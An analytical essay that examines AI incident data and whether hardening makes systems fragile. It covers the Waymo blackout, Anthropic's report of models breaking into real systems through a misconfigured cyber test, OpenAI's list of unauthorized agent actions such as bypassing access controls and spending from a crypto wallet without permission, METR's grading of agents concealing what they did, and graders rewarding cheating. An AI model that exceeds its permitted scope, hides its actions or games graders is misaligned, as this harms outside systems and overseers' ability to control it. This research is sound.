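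The incident fits the sensitivity claim fairly well, because a procedure suited to scattered broken traffic lights failed when the lights all went out at once. It is less clear that Waymo faced a tradeoff. The company responded with a software update that gives cars more information about regional outages, which seems unlikely to make them worse at ordinary intersections. Hiring enough remote staff for a citywide blackout would be closer to the choice in the PLR model, since most would have little to do on a normal day. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how many cars it has per remote operator, so outsiders cannot judge how little spare capacity it had.

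A longer disruption could be worse. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the blackout also knocked out mobile networks, and warns that hundreds of cars could stop in place during an earthquake, flood or fire. Adding staff would not help if the cars had no mobile connection to reach them.

One evening is a poor guide to how safe Waymo's cars are in general. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) examined recorded incidents involving self-driving vehicles from 2014 to 2025. It classed 96% of them as negligible or minor and only three as "substantial". The figures include other companies' vehicles and do not account for distance driven, so they cannot show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. That comparison would require injury rates per mile for both on the same streets. If robotaxis prevent many injuries on ordinary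 days, the harm from rare citywide stoppages would have to be very large to outweigh the benefit.

### Models that left a misconfigured test

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target. The model was told that it had no Internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

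Companies rarely publish how many records they searched for such incidents, but Anthropic did. It first found three incidents in 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the Internet, or one in about 47,000 runs. After finding a fourth that the first search had missed, it scanned about 481 million records of many kinds and found no others as severe. Four incidents in 481 million records is about one in 120 million.

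The two rates differ by a factor of more than 2,000 because most records in the wider search came from situations that offered far less opportunity for this kind of failure. Neither rate measures how likely a model is to misbehave when the opportunity arises. To estimate that, Anthropic rebuilt the situation as a simulation, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The failure had been rare mainly because the circumstances rarely occurred. In Jones and colleagues' terms, the query was very unusual but had a very high elicitation probability.

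Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. None of them included a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within its permitted scope and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. This resembles misspecification in a HOT design, since the testers had prepared for a range of situations that did not include the one that occurred.

There is less evidence that hardening caused the weakness. Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing its task. It had seen milder forms of both in earlier models. It could not identify a single root cause, but more alignment training reduced biased reasoning in a held-out test. Two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time in the rebuilt scenario, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. They did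 so only after stating, correctly this time, that the scenario was simulated, so the figures may not carry over to real systems.

Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because, like the model, it wrongly concluded that nothing real was at stake. The backup computer on Ariane 5 failed for a similar reason, since it had the same fault as the main computer. Anthropic's new monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. The incidents occurred in tests without the released models' cybersecurity safeguards, so they are weak evidence of how often released models would do the same.

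Chance also affected how much harm the incidents did. In one, an internal research model identified its target as a real system and stopped the attack. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the record, it usually continued. A report based only on what happened would therefore understate how serious the incident would usually have been.

### OpenAI's published incidents

OpenAI keeps a public page of cases in which its AI agents acted without authorization. The page listed 19 cases by mid-October 2026, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one case that OpenAI labelled critical, an agent got around access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, an agent paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use.

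Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, but OpenAI often found them months later. A low count for recent months could therefore mean either that its new safeguards work or that OpenAI has not yet found the latest failures. The safeguards include blocking models from the live Internet during training and evaluation.

The list is also selective. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI left out a case in which its agents took over a German wiki forum, because the company considered it similar to incidents it had already shared. Leaving out similar cases may be reasonable if the aim is to illustrate each kind of failure, but the list then cannot be used to estimate how often each kind occurs, because that requires counting repetitions. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that American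 transparency laws would not have covered these events, so disclosure is up to the company.

Training may have caused some of the incidents. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who argues that automated graders probably rewarded cheating they failed to detect, which made cheating more likely the next time. In the hospital case, the grader marked some of the agent's responses as correct and others as incorrect. If Bengio is right, the problem is optimization for a flawed score. In HOT, by contrast, the designer correctly measures the expected losses, and the system becomes vulnerable to others.

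### Studies of severity

Testing the heavy-tail claim requires a large set of AI failures with a numerical measure of harm for each. Existing collections mostly measure something other than harm. *RiskNet* (2026) groups about 265,000 news reports into 54,386 AI incidents, with an average of 4.9 reports each. The number of reports per incident has a heavy tail, with a fitted exponent of 2.53. If that exponent describes incidents with exactly a given number of reports, as is common in such fits, the cumulative exponent is about 1.5. Both exponents describe press attention, and a trivial failure at a famous company may attract more reports than a serious one elsewhere.

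Other researchers grade the harm itself. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses data from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates ten kinds of harm, including physical, financial and environmental harm, from 0 to 5. The paper notes that these ratings are ordinal. They rank incidents but don't measure how far apart they are, so a 4 need not mean twice the harm of a 2. Nobody can calculate a power-law exponent from such ratings, and a scale that stops at 5 cannot distinguish a disaster from one a thousand times larger.

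In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, graded 44 incidents by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it did to hide this. In 25 of them the agent did both to some degree, but none involved effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from logs. The grades describe the agent's behaviour, which can be very bad without causing much damage. METR selected some of the incidents because they were interesting and says it cannot rule out much more severe ones that companies missed or did not report.

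The general databases have looser boundaries. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near misses, while the OECD's monitor keeps a separate category for events that could plausibly have led to harm. The paper also argues that AI harms are so underreported that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a lower bound for most kinds of harm. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 entries, says that some uncertainty about the facts of incidents, their severity and the extent of harm is unavoidable.

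Underreporting can make the tail look heavier than it is if it mainly affects small incidents. Suppose 10,000 incidents each cost \$1,000, 100 cost \$100,000 each and one costs \$10 million. Each hundredfold increase in cost makes incidents 100 times rarer, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. If journalists report 1% of the small incidents, 10% of the medium ones and the single large one, the record contains 100, 10 and 1 incidents respectively. The apparent exponent is 0.5, and anyone who trusted it would greatly overestimate how much of the harm comes from large incidents.

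### Denominators and comparisons

Even a complete list of incidents would not show whether AI systems are becoming more or less fragile without data on how much the systems are used. If use of a system grows tenfold and its incidents double, the rate of incidents per use has fallen by 80%. Companies know how many queries, agent runs or miles their systems have completed, but seldom publish these counts alongside their incidents. They could also estimate failure rates from random samples of real use. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI method that looks for signs of failure in how users respond. It can find kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for, but probably misses those that users don't notice.

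A common severity scale would have to use quantities that one can add up, such as money lost, hours of disruption or people injured. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* recommends validated scales like those used for traffic injuries. These would make incidents comparable across databases, although a scale with a few categories would still not show how much the largest events differ in size.

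To test the suppression claim, researchers would have to follow systems for years and check whether preventing small failures leads to larger ones later, for example because people stop supervising a system that rarely goes wrong or give it more important work. None of these incident collections tracks how much people rely on the systems. A steady fall in small incidents followed by a large one would fit the claim, but we would also expect that pattern if hardening simply worked better on small failures than on large ones.

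The sensitivity claim is easier to test, because researchers can rerun the circumstances of an incident. Anthropic's rebuilt scenario comes close, but it compares models whose training differed in many ways. A better experiment would run the same misconfigured test on one model before and after safety training.
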